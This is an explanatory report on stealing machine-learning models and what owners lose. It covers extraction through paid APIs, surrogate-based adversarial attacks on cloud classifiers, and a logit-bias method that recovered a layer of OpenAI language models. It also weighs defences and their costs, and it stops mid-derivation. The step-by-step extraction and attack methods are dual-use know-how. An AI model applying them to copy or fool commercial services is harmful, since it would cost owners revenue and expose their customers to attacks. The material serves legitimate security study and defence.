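# Commercial harm from stolen machine-learning models: unpaid use, resale, and attacks prepared on a copy

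## How a model can be stolen and what its owner can lose

Model theft means copying a machine-learning model without the permission of its owner, the company that trained the model or sells access to it. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the program does a task well, such as sorting photographs, flagging spam or writing text. Because a good model takes a lot of money and skill to make, companies often keep the weights on their own machines and charge for the model's answers. A thief can rebuild the model from those answers or take the file of weights. The owner may then lose customers to free copies or to a competitor, and someone may use the copy to work out how to fool the original.

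### How owners sell a model

Customers reach the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send inputs, called queries, and receive outputs. In the usual arrangement for language models, according to *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the provider runs the model, checks who is calling, limits how fast they may call, and bills by the token (a word or part of a word). Resellers and other intermediaries may stand between the provider and the developers who build on its model.

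Image services tend to charge by the query instead. Google Cloud's *Vision API Product Search pricing* gives customers 1,000 images a month free, then charges $4.50 per thousand up to five million images and $1.80 per thousand from there to 20 million. Google Cloud's general image-analysis service bills each kind of analysis separately, so a customer who wants to detect both faces and objects in one picture pays for two units. Token pricing also charges for each query, based on its length and the length of the answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million tokens received, so a 1,000-token question with a 500-token answer costs 2.8 cents.

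The owner has already spent far more than these small charges to build the model. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Llama 3 405B, a language model from Meta, took 30.84 million hours of work by graphics processors, with up to 16,000 running at once. That is 80 days with all 16,000 running without a break. At an assumed rent of $2 per processor-hour, it comes to about $62 million, not counting staff or data. People must also gather examples, label them (often with expert help), choose the training settings, and usually repeat the whole cycle several times, according to *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023). *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) adds that the search for a good design often costs more than the final training run.

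A trained model is stored as a file of weights. Llama 3 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on one ordinary hard drive. Meta gives these weights away, but large models that their owners keep private are similar in scale. Producing the weights takes months and a building full of chips, while copying them takes about as long as copying any other file of that size.

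### Two ways to get a copy

The first route is extraction, which means building a copy of a model from its answers to queries. The copier collects inputs, sends them through the API like any other customer, records the answers, and trains a new model to reproduce them. The new model, called a surrogate, imitates the original but has its own weights.

A copier can solve for the weights of a very simple model exactly, without training. For example, a service might estimate rents by multiplying floor area, number of rooms and age of the building by three secret numbers and adding up the results. Three well-chosen queries give three equations with three unknowns, which the copier can solve with school algebra. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) state that, in general, a copier can recover a model of this kind from as many answers as the model has inputs, provided the owner adds no noise to the answers.

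To copy a larger model, the copier has to train a surrogate, which only approximates the original. Jagielski and colleagues tried this on a model that reads digits in photographs of house numbers. The original had learned from 73,257 labelled pictures and was right 97.4% of the time. With only 250 queries, few enough to fit inside Google Cloud's free monthly allowance, they built a surrogate that was right 95.8% of the time. But they also used all the original's training pictures, without the labels, and trained the surrogate on its own predicted labels for the pictures they had not queried. A surrogate trained on the 250 answers alone was right only 79.3% of the time.

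The copier in that experiment saved on labels but not on pictures. Papers on extraction commonly assume that the copier saves money on both. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* and found that it often fails, because the attacks work well mainly for someone who already holds data like the owner's. Their example is CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs, which commercial services would label for $2,000 to $2,400. A copier with no suitable photographs can send computer-generated images instead, but one well-known method of doing this needs 20 million queries, which would cost about $49,500 in a month at Google Cloud's Product Search rates. A copier who already had 3,000 of the right photographs, which Shafran and colleagues found enough for a usable copy, would pay about $9 at the same rates. Whether extraction saves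 money therefore depends on the price per query, the number of queries, and what the copier could have bought elsewhere.

A copier without real data also has trouble telling a good surrogate from a bad one. In *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) ran an earlier method on the same kind of photographs and found that the surrogate's accuracy rose and fell during the attack. The surrogate was right 51% of the time after 7.4 million queries and 74% of the time after 8.8 million. A copier who stopped at either point would not know how good the surrogate was without real photographs to test it on.

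The other way to steal a model is to copy its weights. A phone app that identifies plants in the woods, where there is no signal, has to store its model on the phone, and a user who unpacks the app's files may be able to copy it without sending any queries. An employee with access to a company's servers could copy a much larger model. Either way, the thief gets the original model, including its errors. A big language model still needs expensive chips to run, so the thief avoids the cost of training but not the cost of running the model.

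Some of these copies are made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) notes that many providers forbid customers from distilling their models in their terms of service, and people disagree about whether a customer who breaks such a term has stolen anything.

### What makes a copy good

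Whether a copy should be judged by its accuracy or its fidelity depends on what it is for. Accuracy is how often the copy is right, and fidelity is how often it agrees with the original, mistakes included. Suppose a spam filter misjudges ten emails out of a hundred. If a copy also misjudges ten, but a different ten, it has the same accuracy as the original, 90%. Its fidelity is 80%, because the two disagree about twenty emails. A copy that misjudges the same ten emails as the original also has an accuracy of 90%, but its fidelity is 100%.

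Someone who wants the service for its own sake cares about accuracy, and would be pleased if the copy avoided some of the original's errors. Jagielski and colleagues call this motive theft. Their word for the other motive, studying a model in order to attack it, is reconnaissance, and here fidelity counts for more, since the original's errors are what the attacker is after. (In everyday speech both kinds of copier may be thieves; the technical papers use the word more narrowly.)

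### How a copy helps an attacker

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, gives the example of a stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it. A driver still recognizes the stop sign, but a camera system that reads road signs may take it for something else.

The hard part for the attacker is knowing where to put the stickers. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute a gradient, which shows how much the model's score for "stop sign" would rise or fall if each point in the picture were made slightly lighter or darker. The attacker changes the points that matter most, computes the gradient again, and repeats this until another answer scores higher. Researchers call having the weights white-box access. Someone with black-box access can only send in pictures and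 read the answers, and has to look for weak spots by trial and error.

A surrogate solves this problem, because the attacker has its weights and can design the stickers on it at leisure before putting them on a real sign. If the original model also misreads the sign, the adversarial example has transferred. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on one model that also fool another, so if 60 out of 100 sticker designs made on the surrogate work on the original, the rate is 60%. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) points out that the two models need not have the same design or training data. Examples can still transfer because models for the same task tend to draw their boundaries between categories in similar places.

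A second advantage of working on a copy is that the owner is less likely to notice. An attacker who experiments on the live service has to send it many odd-looking queries, which the owner might spot, and *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2021) gives avoiding that risk as a reason to use a copy. *Model Extraction*, a short guide from the American research organisation RAND, compares the stolen copy to a training range. The advantage is smaller if building the copy took thousands of queries to the live service.

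As Jagielski and colleagues argue, more attacks should transfer from a surrogate with higher fidelity. But fidelity on ordinary inputs can overstate how closely a surrogate matches the original. When they copied a classifier of clothing pictures, the surrogate agreed with the original on 93.4% of normal test pictures but only 67.1% of pictures altered to fool the original. Because training is partly random, two models that learn from the same data can still disagree on unusual inputs, which are the ones that matter to an attacker.

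Transfer rates from different papers are also hard to compare. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, looked at twelve papers that reported them and found that the largest alteration allowed to a picture ranged from 0.01 to 0.90. Larger alterations fool more models, so a high transfer rate may reflect the size of the alterations more than the quality of the copy.

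An attacker does not always need a copy. NIST reports that recent black-box methods can fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries in typical cases. It also reports that attackers got past one commercial detector of phishing pages (fake sites that collect passwords) with simple tricks such as cropping and blurring. To attribute successful attacks to the theft, one has to know how often attacks would have succeeded without a copy. If 20 out of 100 attempts succeed without a copy and 50 out of 100 succeed with one, the copy accounts for 30 of the 50 successes.

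### What it costs the owner

The most direct loss is unpaid use. A customer who has a working copy can cancel the subscription and run as many queries as the hardware allows. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020) gives the thief's likely motive as unlimited use without the cost of preparing a model or a fee for every query. The thief may also sell access to the copy or build a rival product on it, and the owner can then lose customers who had no part in the theft. A copy can also be used to prepare attacks on the original model. These may harm the owner's customers, for example by getting bad mail past their spam filter, and the owner then loses money on repairs, refunds and cancelled contracts.

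Unpaid use and resale reduce the owner's revenue through displaced sales, meaning payments the owner would have received had the stolen model not existed. Valuing all use of the copy at the list price can overstate this loss. Suppose 1,000 people use a stolen copy of a service that costs $10 a month. Their use is worth $10,000 a month at the list price, but if only one in ten would have paid, the owner loses 100 sales, or $1,000 a month in revenue. If serving each customer costs the owner $3 a month, the lost profit is $700 a month.

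A rival's revenue from a stolen model can understate the owner's loss. Suppose the rival charges $4 a month for the same service and signs up 300 people, 200 of whom would otherwise have paid the owner $10 a month. The rival takes in $1,200 a month, but the owner loses $2,000. If the owner then cuts its price to $8 to keep its remaining 2,000 customers, it loses another $4,000 a month, which a count of lost customers would miss.

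The copier's savings are different from the owner's loss. If the owner spent $5 million on a model and someone builds a good surrogate for $50,000, the copier may have saved $4.95 million, but the owner has not lost that amount, because it still has its model and can still sell it. If the copier never uses the surrogate, the owner has lost no sales and has earned the query fees.

Most of the technical literature does not estimate these sums. Wang, Yang and Ding write that an attacker can stop paying or start competing, "potentially leading to financial losses", but they don't estimate those losses. Nguyen and colleagues say that extraction threatens the competitiveness of companies that sell models. RAND lists lost revenue, a damaged reputation and trouble attracting investment, but gives no figure for any of them. Shafran and colleagues did estimate amounts of money, but for the copier's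 costs rather than the owner's losses.

The 2025 review by Oliynyk and colleagues shows how common it is to study model theft without measuring the owner's lost sales. They compared 47 papers on stealing image classifiers by what the attacker knew, how many queries the attack used, and whether the researchers measured accuracy, fidelity or transfer. The comparison does not include lost sales. They would like researchers to report the real cost of training a surrogate, and they consider how to price a model an open question. For now, they suggest adding up the query fees at public prices as a lower bound on what the model cost.

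## Copying pay-per-query models at BigML and Amazon (2016)

By 2016 a company with data but no machine-learning staff could upload a table to a cloud service, which trained a model on it and then answered queries for a small fee. Two of these services, Google and BigML, also let customers charge others for querying their models. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that, for the simple kinds of model these services offered, someone could buy a few answers, work out the model from them, and stop paying. This often cost less than a dollar.

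The researchers ran live attacks on BigML and Amazon, but only against models they had trained in their own accounts on public data, and they told the affected services in February 2016. No owner lost money. The case shows what copying would have cost a dishonest customer, and any loss to an owner is inferred from that.

A BigML or Google customer who charges others for queries could have lost money to copying. So could the service itself, if it charges little for training and expects to earn the money back from queries. A customer could have such a service train a model on a huge table, copy the model, and leave. For a logistic regression, the simplest model on offer, the number of queries needed to copy it depends on the number of inputs, not the number of training records, so the service would lose most on the models that cost it most to train.

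### Solving for a logistic regression

A logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. With d inputs, the total t and the probability y are

t = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

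Anyone who sees y can invert the curve to get t = ln(y / (1 − y)), so each returned probability gives one linear equation in the d weights and the constant b. It therefore takes only d + 1 queries to find them all, as long as no query is a combination of the others.

Suppose a lender sells access to a model that estimates the chance that a borrower will default. It has two inputs, the number of payments the borrower has missed before (x₁) and the number of years in the current job (x₂). A copier sends three made-up borrowers:

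- No missed payments and no years in the job: the answer is 20%. Since both inputs are zero, b = ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.386.
- One missed payment and no years: the answer is 50%. So w₁ + b = ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, and w₁ = 1.386.
- No missed payments and one year: the answer is 10%. So w₂ + b = ln(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.197, and w₂ = −0.811.

The copier now has the whole model. For a borrower with two missed payments and one year in the job, t = 2 × 1.386 − 0.811 − 1.386 = 0.575, which the curve converts to 64%. A paid query to the lender's model would return the same answer.

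Amazon and BigML made copying easy by returning precise probabilities, to 16 significant digits at Amazon and five decimal places at BigML. Tramèr and colleagues first tried the method offline on a set of yes-or-no models. Copying a model took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and each copy agreed with its original on every input they tested. At Google's minimum fee of $0.50 per thousand queries, 113 queries would have cost less than six cents.

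Models with more than two possible answers have a set of weights for each answer. The equations are then no longer linear, so the copier uses a computer to search for weights that fit all the responses. A model that classifies small pictures of handwritten digits has 64 inputs and ten possible answers, which gives 10 × 65 = 650 unknowns, and 650 queries recovered it. Small neural networks took more queries. For one with 2,225 unknown weights, 1,112 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.2% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.96%. Those 11,125 queries would have cost about $5.56 at Google's rate.

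### Finding the paths in a decision tree

BigML let owners charge only for decision trees, which have to be copied by a different method. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a loan is above a certain amount, and the results lead to an endpoint, called a leaf, that holds the answer and a confidence score. Two borrowers who reach the same leaf get the same response, so there is no smooth formula to solve.

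The confidence scores still reveal the tree. They usually differ from leaf to leaf, so a copier can use them to tell which leaf an input reaches. The copier sends one input, notes the score, and changes one feature at a time. If the score changes when the loan rises from $1,000 to $9,000, the tree must split on loan size somewhere between those amounts. The copier tries $5,000, then $3,000 or $7,000 depending on the result, and keeps halving the gap until the threshold is clear. Each new score reveals another leaf to explore, and the search ends when no unexplored leaves remain.

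BigML also accepted queries with some features left blank. When the tree reached a question about a missing feature, it stopped there and returned the score for that point. A copier could therefore start with an entirely blank query and read the tree from the top down. Tramèr and colleagues compared copying with and without blanks on eight trees from BigML's public gallery. On the largest, with 318 leaves, blanks cut the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609. Blanks also helped when leaves shared a score. A tree built from a survey on how Americans like their steak had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct outputs. Without blanks, the copy missed some branches and agreed with the original on 92.5% of test inputs, while the method with blanks recovered the whole tree.

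### What the live attacks cost

The table gives the results on the two services. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction. BigML's minimum price was $0.10 to $5 per thousand queries, depending on the customer's subscription, and the model's owner could charge more.

| Service | Model | Queries | Seconds | Fidelity | Query fees in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression, artificial data ("Circles") | 278 | 28 | 100% | $0.03 |
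| Amazon | Logistic regression, iris flowers | 644 | 68 | 100% | $0.07 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 650 | 70 | 100% | $0.07 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, adult incomes | 1,485 | 149 | 100% | $0.15 |
| BigML | Decision tree, German credit records | 1,150 | 631 | 100% | $0.12–$5.75 |
| BigML | Decision tree, steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 | 100% | $0.40–$20.07 |

The "Circles" model has two inputs, so by the d + 1 rule three queries should have been enough. It took 278 because Amazon by default sorted each numerical input into bins before the model used it, and Tramèr and colleagues first had to find the bin edges by looking for points where the answer jumped. Amazon did not document all of this processing, so they guessed at the missing parts and tested each guess by trying to extract a model with it. Most of the time went on waiting for replies, which each took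 about a tenth of a second at Amazon and half a second at BigML.

### When copying pays

A customer who has found a useful model can go on paying or make a copy. Let p be the fee per query and N the number of queries the customer still expects to make. Copying takes q queries at the same fee and costs a further T for training the copy, including the time of whoever does it. Each later query then costs h to run on the customer's own machine. Copying saves money when

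q·p + T + N·h < N·p

Copying saves money only if N is larger than (q·p + T) / (p − h). If running the copy costs as much per query as the fee, copying never saves money.

When T and h are close to zero, the fee cancels out and the customer gains once N exceeds q. Tramèr and colleagues made this comparison when they wrote that anyone who wants more than 1,150 predictions from the credit tree has a financial reason to copy it. Even a modest T changes the result.

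A lender who used that tree to check 20,000 applications at $5 per thousand queries would pay $100. Copying the tree and using the copy would cost about $56: $5.75 in query fees, perhaps $50 for a programmer's time, and $0.20 to run the copy 20,000 times at a cent per thousand. The lender would save about $44. Copying becomes cheaper than paying per query at roughly 11,200 applications.

If the lender instead wanted 20,000 predictions from the income model at Amazon, the low fee would keep the extraction queries to $0.15, but the programmer would still cost $50. Buying the 20,000 predictions would cost only $2. Because copying saves so little per prediction at that fee, the lender would need about 557,000 predictions to recover the cost of copying.

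The owner's loss differs from the lender's saving. In the first case the lender saves $44, but the owner's side takes in $5.75 instead of a possible $100, so it loses up to $94.25 in revenue. If the lender would have bought only 5,000 predictions at that price, the loss is $19.25. A reseller of the copy can count all of its customers' queries in N, so copying may be profitable for the reseller even when it would not save money for any one customer.

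A copy can also save an attacker fees on the queries needed for a further attack. An earlier attack had reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model by querying it repeatedly. Reconstructing the faces of all 40 people in the training data would have taken around 800,000 queries to the live model. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to make a close copy, then ran the attack on that. At Google's minimum fee, this would have reduced the bill from $400 to about $21.

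### Copying larger models

ResNet-34, a common design for image classifiers, has about 21 million weights, far too many to recover by solving equations. The copier has to train a surrogate instead, which increases both q and T. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models: Real Threat or Boogeyman?* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) tested whether copying is still a threat at this scale. It used a method called Knockoff nets, in which the copier sends the model many ordinary photographs, most of them unrelated to its task, and trains a surrogate on the probabilities the model returns.

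They trained five image classifiers and queried each with the same 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, to build a copy of it. The copy of the traffic sign classifier was 94.8% accurate, compared with 98.1% for the original. For three others (everyday objects, bird species, and a mix of animals and vehicles), the copies were 2 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the originals. The copy of the classifier that grades eye disease from retina scans did worst, at 53.5% compared with 71.1%.

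These results depended on both the originals and the surrogates starting from models already trained on ImageNet. When Atli and colleagues attacked a small traffic-sign model that they had trained from scratch, the surrogate was right 54.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the original. The choice of photographs also mattered. Querying the other four models with retina scans produced surrogates that were right between 3.9% and 41.9% of the time.

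An owner could also detect the unrelated photographs that an attacker sends as queries. A filter that Atli and colleagues placed in front of the eye-disease and traffic-sign models caught 99% of the attacker's queries and wrongly stopped about 1% of honest ones. On the everyday-objects model, it caught only 63% and stopped 44% of honest queries, because many of the attacker's photographs also showed everyday objects. They still concluded that the threat is real, because a copier who knows what the model does can collect suitable photographs and send queries that look like honest ones. They argued this without running a further attack, but the copy of a house-number model that Jagielski and colleagues made with 250 queries supports it.

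Shafran and colleagues accept that such an attack works but dispute that it saves much, calling the practical threat "often exaggerated". They compare copying with building a model, whereas the formula above compares it with continuing to pay. If a copier already has the right photographs, the owner's model supplies only the labels, which the copier could buy elsewhere. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, copies trained on the owner's answers did almost exactly as well as models trained on the true labels, and learned no faster. Using fewer photographs also lowers accuracy. With a tenth of the original's training pictures, the copy was right 79.2% of the time, against 95.5% for the original. The copy made for about $9 in fees used even fewer photographs, and its low price partly reflects its much worse performance.

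A copier who has no photographs and sends 20 million generated pictures instead would have to pay less than $0.00012 per query to keep the total below $2,400, the price of ordinary labels. Amazon charged close to that for a simple prediction in 2016, but Google Cloud now charges far more for an image.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, agreed that earlier work had exaggerated the cost-effectiveness of extraction, and then developed a method that needs far fewer queries and less computing. They replaced generated images with free public photographs from ImageNet, chosen by comparing its category names with those of the target model. They also trained the surrogate on low-resolution pictures first, which takes less computing. With 100,000 queries, the surrogate for a CIFAR-10 model was right 94.4% of the time, against 95.0% for the original. When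 they ran the older method with 20 million generated queries, it reached 41% accuracy and took five times as long.

The 41% probably makes the older approach look worse than it is. Published attacks using 20 million artificial queries have reached between 88% and 94% on the same kind of photographs when the copier received probabilities, as here, and one attack reached 79% using only the predicted categories. The saving in queries is still large, and at Google Cloud's Product Search rates it cuts the bill from about $49,500 to about $446. For this task, copying has become cheaper than paying $2,000 or more for labels. Whether it is also cheaper than remaining a paying customer depends on how many pictures the customer needs to sort. A customer with 50,000 pictures would pay about $221 in fees, less than the $446 for copying, so would have no reason to copy. A customer with a million would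 pay about $4,500.

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) tried to find out, among other things, how far q can fall. They attacked each of three CIFAR-10 models in 180 ways, combining three surrogate designs, three sources of pictures, five query budgets from 1,000 to 45,000, and four ways of choosing which pictures to send. The copier saw only the predicted category, not the probabilities. The table shows the surrogates' accuracy in the attacks on one of the models, which was itself 93.6% accurate.

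| Copier's pictures | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| The original's own training pictures | 84.5% | 93.1% |
| Other photographs of the same kinds of things | 71.6% | 85.9% |
| Pictures from an image generator | 68.3% | 78.5% |

The last row is the most relevant to the dispute about cost. Ten thousand queries would cost about $41 at the rates above, and the copier needs only a free image generator and the category names, not photographs. The surrogate is wrong about one time in five, too often for many commercial uses. The copier may not realise this, because the generated pictures are easier to classify than real ones. In one test where queries were not carefully chosen, a surrogate scored 95% on the copier's own generated pictures and 74% on real photographs.

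Oliynyk and colleagues also found that training a model from scratch protects it less than Atli's results suggest. A surrogate that started from a public ImageNet model and was trained on 45,000 suitable images was 96.7% accurate, better than the original. Fidelity was harder to achieve. With the same number of queries, surrogates reproduced 95% to 98% of the originals' correct answers but only 21% to 51% of their mistakes, which are what an attacker wants.

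Extracting an image classifier is cheap when the copier has suitable pictures or when the task resembles what public collections already cover. The picture is less clear for specialist models. Shafran and colleagues note that medical labels are expensive, which makes copying a medical model more attractive, but Atli and colleagues had the least success copying the retina model with public photographs.

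All of these experiments used models that the researchers ran themselves. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) reports copying two commercial models, from OpenAI and Cohere, that turn text into lists of numbers for search. The queries cost $88 and $68, and the whole attack cost less than $300 before tax. Cohere's model was easier to copy, probably because it started from a variant of BERT, a public language model that the copiers also used.

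### One layer of OpenAI's models

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues revived the equation-solving approach for much larger models, but recovered only one layer. A language model finishes each step by giving a score to every token in its vocabulary, which may contain tens of thousands. Its last layer computes these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers. In OpenAI's model ada that list has 1,024 entries, so the score lists can vary in only 1,024 independent ways, however many prompts an attacker tries. An attacker who collects more than 1,024 score lists can count the independent ones to find the length of the internal list, which is the model's width. The same calculation gives the layer's weights, except for a scrambling that the attack cannot undo.

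OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens, but it let customers add a bonus to the score of any token they chose. Carlini and colleagues used the bonus to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a fixed one for comparison, so they could recover the full list of scores. OpenAI gave permission in advance and confirmed the results. Extracting the layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for a larger model, babbage. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, the researchers measured the width for $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the full layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000, and did not do it.

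One layer cannot substitute for the service because it cannot answer a query. It therefore saves no fees in the break-even formula and displaces no sales. In LLaMA 65B, a Meta model with a known design, the same layer holds about 262 million of 65 billion weights, or 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw "no immediate practical consequences" of learning the layer and no obvious way to recover the next one.

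A model's width may have some value to a competitor because it hints at the model's size and therefore its running cost. OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, but let them publish the widths of older models it had withdrawn. The clearest commercial harm came afterwards, when OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested forbidding customers to use token bonuses and returned probabilities in the same query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive but would also stop honest customers from using the two together.

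### Defences that raise the price

None of these defences makes copying impossible, and they are easier to judge by how much they change its price. Raising the fee for everyone does little, because p appears on both sides of the formula, so a higher fee makes copying more expensive but also increases what the copier saves. A useful defence has to make the copier send more queries or pay more for each one, while leaving an honest customer's bill about the same.

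The simplest defence is to return an answer without its probability. Tramèr and colleagues found that copying a logistic regression with an older method then took about 2,050 queries, up from 41. At Google's minimum fee, that raises the price from $0.02 to about $1. For models with several possible answers, the price rises from $0.13 to $13. Small neural networks took 108,200 queries, or $54, and the researchers doubted that copying one would still save money. Honest customers lose the probabilities too. A bank that approves clear cases automatically and sends doubtful ones to its staff needs them to tell which cases are doubtful.

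Rounding the probabilities is a milder defence than withholding them, but also a weaker one. Rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to the attack on logistic regressions with several possible answers. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one with no probabilities. For some decision trees, rounding to three or four places was enough to spoil the attack.

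For image models, the effect of hiding probabilities depends on the task. Atli and colleagues compared copies made using probabilities with copies made using only the predicted label. Without probabilities, the copy of a model that recognizes 200 bird species dropped from 54.8% to 18.0% accuracy, but the copy of a traffic-sign model hardly changed. Copying has also improved since then, and Oliynyk and colleagues obtained all their results without probabilities.

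An owner could instead ask each customer to pay in advance for more than 100,000 queries. Atli and colleagues mention this as a way to stop a copier from spreading an attack over many small accounts that each look harmless. At $4.50 per thousand queries, the deposit would be at least $450, which would shut out customers who need only a few hundred answers.

In 2022, Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot published a defence that makes a customer's computer solve a puzzle before the API releases each answer. The computer tries random strings until one produces a code that begins with enough zeros. The API sets a harder puzzle for queries that reveal more about the training data. The defence doesn't make the answers less accurate. In their experiments, honest customers waited at most twice as long, while one kind of attacker took 100 times as long. At a tenth of a second per query, a hundredfold delay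 would increase the time for 100,000 queries from under three hours to almost twelve days.

The hundredfold figure is for an attack that sends photographs unrelated to the model's task. A copier with photographs related to the task would send much the same queries as an honest customer and would probably get puzzles that are nearly as easy. Honest customers also have to pay for extra electricity and wait longer for answers. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest that an owner could instead charge more for queries that reveal more about the model, which would save the electricity but make bills harder to predict.

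*Caliber*, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, adds random noise only to the scores an API returns to accounts that a detector flags as possible copiers, so most customers are unaffected. The owner chooses how much accuracy a flagged account should keep, and a formula calculates the noise needed. In one test, the owner's image model was 64.0% accurate on a hard task with 100 categories. A surrogate of the same design reached 61.0% without noise and 50.2% at a setting that keeps three quarters of the original model's accuracy.

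A copier can cancel the noise by sending each picture many times and averaging the answers. An almost clean copy took 16 repeats, and a usable one took between four and eight. At Google Cloud's Product Search rates, 16 repeats of the 25,000 pictures in that test would raise the bill from $108 to about $1,800. The owner can make exact repeats useless by always adding the same noise to the same picture. With this defence, the copy stayed at 50.3% even after 16 repeats. The copier would have to alter each picture slightly to get fresh noise.

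Customers whom the detector never flags lose nothing. A customer flagged by mistake gets wrong answers more often until the owner lifts the flag. Wang and colleagues point out that owners can flag accounts more freely when the penalty is milder than a ban, but more honest customers may then receive degraded answers. Customers who use the full list of scores notice first, because the scores change even at settings too mild to alter many final answers. Wang and colleagues measured all this on models that they ran themselves, as is common for defences. In a review of 120 studies of language-model services, Zhou and colleagues found that researchers tested defences on production services at less than half the rate at which they tested attacks on them.

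## Fooling image classifiers at MetaMind, Amazon and Google through a surrogate (2016–2017)

Hiding the probabilities makes close copying much more expensive, but someone who only wants to fool a model needs only a much rougher copy. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained rough surrogates of image classifiers at MetaMind (which offered neural networks through an API), Amazon and Google, and used them to design altered pictures. The services misclassified between 84% and 96% of these pictures. At Amazon and Google, 800 labels were enough, which would have cost about 8 cents at Amazon's price that year and 40 cents at Google's minimum fee.

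The researchers had trained all three original models themselves by uploading labelled pictures to their own accounts. The services did not reveal the weights, so the researchers attacked the models without knowing how they worked inside. Nobody else used the models, and no owner lost money. The researchers told the three companies about the attacks.

The task was also much easier than what most paid image services do. All three models classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a public set of 70,000 greyscale images measuring 28 by 28 pixels. The Google service was the Prediction API, which trained models on customers' own data. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) distinguishes it from Google's Cloud Vision, which Google had trained on large amounts of its own data and sold ready to use.

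### Training the surrogate from labels

For the attack on MetaMind, Papernot and colleagues started with 150 pictures of digits that were not in the original model's training data. They asked the service to label the pictures and trained a neural network, the surrogate, on the answers. They then made a new picture from each old one by shifting every pixel by a tenth of the range from black to white. The surrogate's gradient showed which way to shift each pixel to change the score for the picture's label. They sent the new pictures to the service for labels, trained the surrogate again on the larger collection, and repeated the process.

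The new pictures lay in directions where the surrogate's answers were changing, so their labels helped locate where the original's answers changed too. Surrogates trained on pictures of random noise failed to learn.

The collection doubled in every round. Papernot and colleagues reported 6,400 queries, which is 100 doubled six times (150 doubled six times would be 9,600). After six rounds, the surrogate classified 81.2% of test digits correctly, compared with 95% for MetaMind's model. A second surrogate, which started from 100 digits the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, reached 67.0%.

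They then used each surrogate to alter 10,000 test digits. MetaMind's model misread 84.2% of the digits altered with the first surrogate and 78.7% of those altered with the second, although the second surrogate was much less accurate.

For Amazon and Google, the researchers started with 100 digits and stopped after doubling the set three times, at 800 queries. Their best surrogates at that point were logistic regressions, which are simpler than neural networks.

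| Service | Errors on unaltered digits | Queries | Errors on altered digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 5.0% | 6,400 | 84.2% |
| Amazon | 7.8% | 800 | 96.2% |
| Google | 8% | 800 | 88.9% |

Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a logistic regression, like the surrogate. At Google, a surrogate trained with 2,000 queries raised the error rate to 97.7%. To limit queries, the researchers made new versions of only 400 pictures in each later round, not the whole collection.

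The last column includes digits that the services would have misread anyway. Subtracting the error rate on unaltered digits leaves an increase of about 79 percentage points at MetaMind, 88 at Amazon and 81 at Google. The alterations were also large: each pixel's brightness changed by 30% of the range from black to white, which covers a digit in visible noise but leaves it readable to a person.

The attacker had little control over which wrong answer the model gave. As the alterations grew, MetaMind's model classified most digits as 4 or 8. An attacker could use such errors to disrupt a service, but could not reliably turn a 1 on a cheque into a 9.

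### Why a rough copy is enough

The researchers altered the pictures with one step of a method called the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the surrogate's loss at x)

Here x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one, and the loss measures how wrong the surrogate's answer is. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel, so every pixel moves by the same distance, ε, in the direction that makes the surrogate's answer worse. The surrogate therefore has to get these directions right, but not the gradient's size at each pixel.

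A simple linear model shows how much weaker an attack becomes when some pixels are changed in the wrong direction. Suppose the original model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "3" if the total is above zero. Suppose also that each weight is either a or −a. An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the total. Each change lowers it by ε·a, so together they lower it by n·ε·a.

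An attacker with a surrogate gets the sign right for a share s of the weights. Those pixels lower the score and the others raise it, so the total falls by

s·n·ε·a − (1 − s)·n·ε·a = (2s − 1)·n·ε·a

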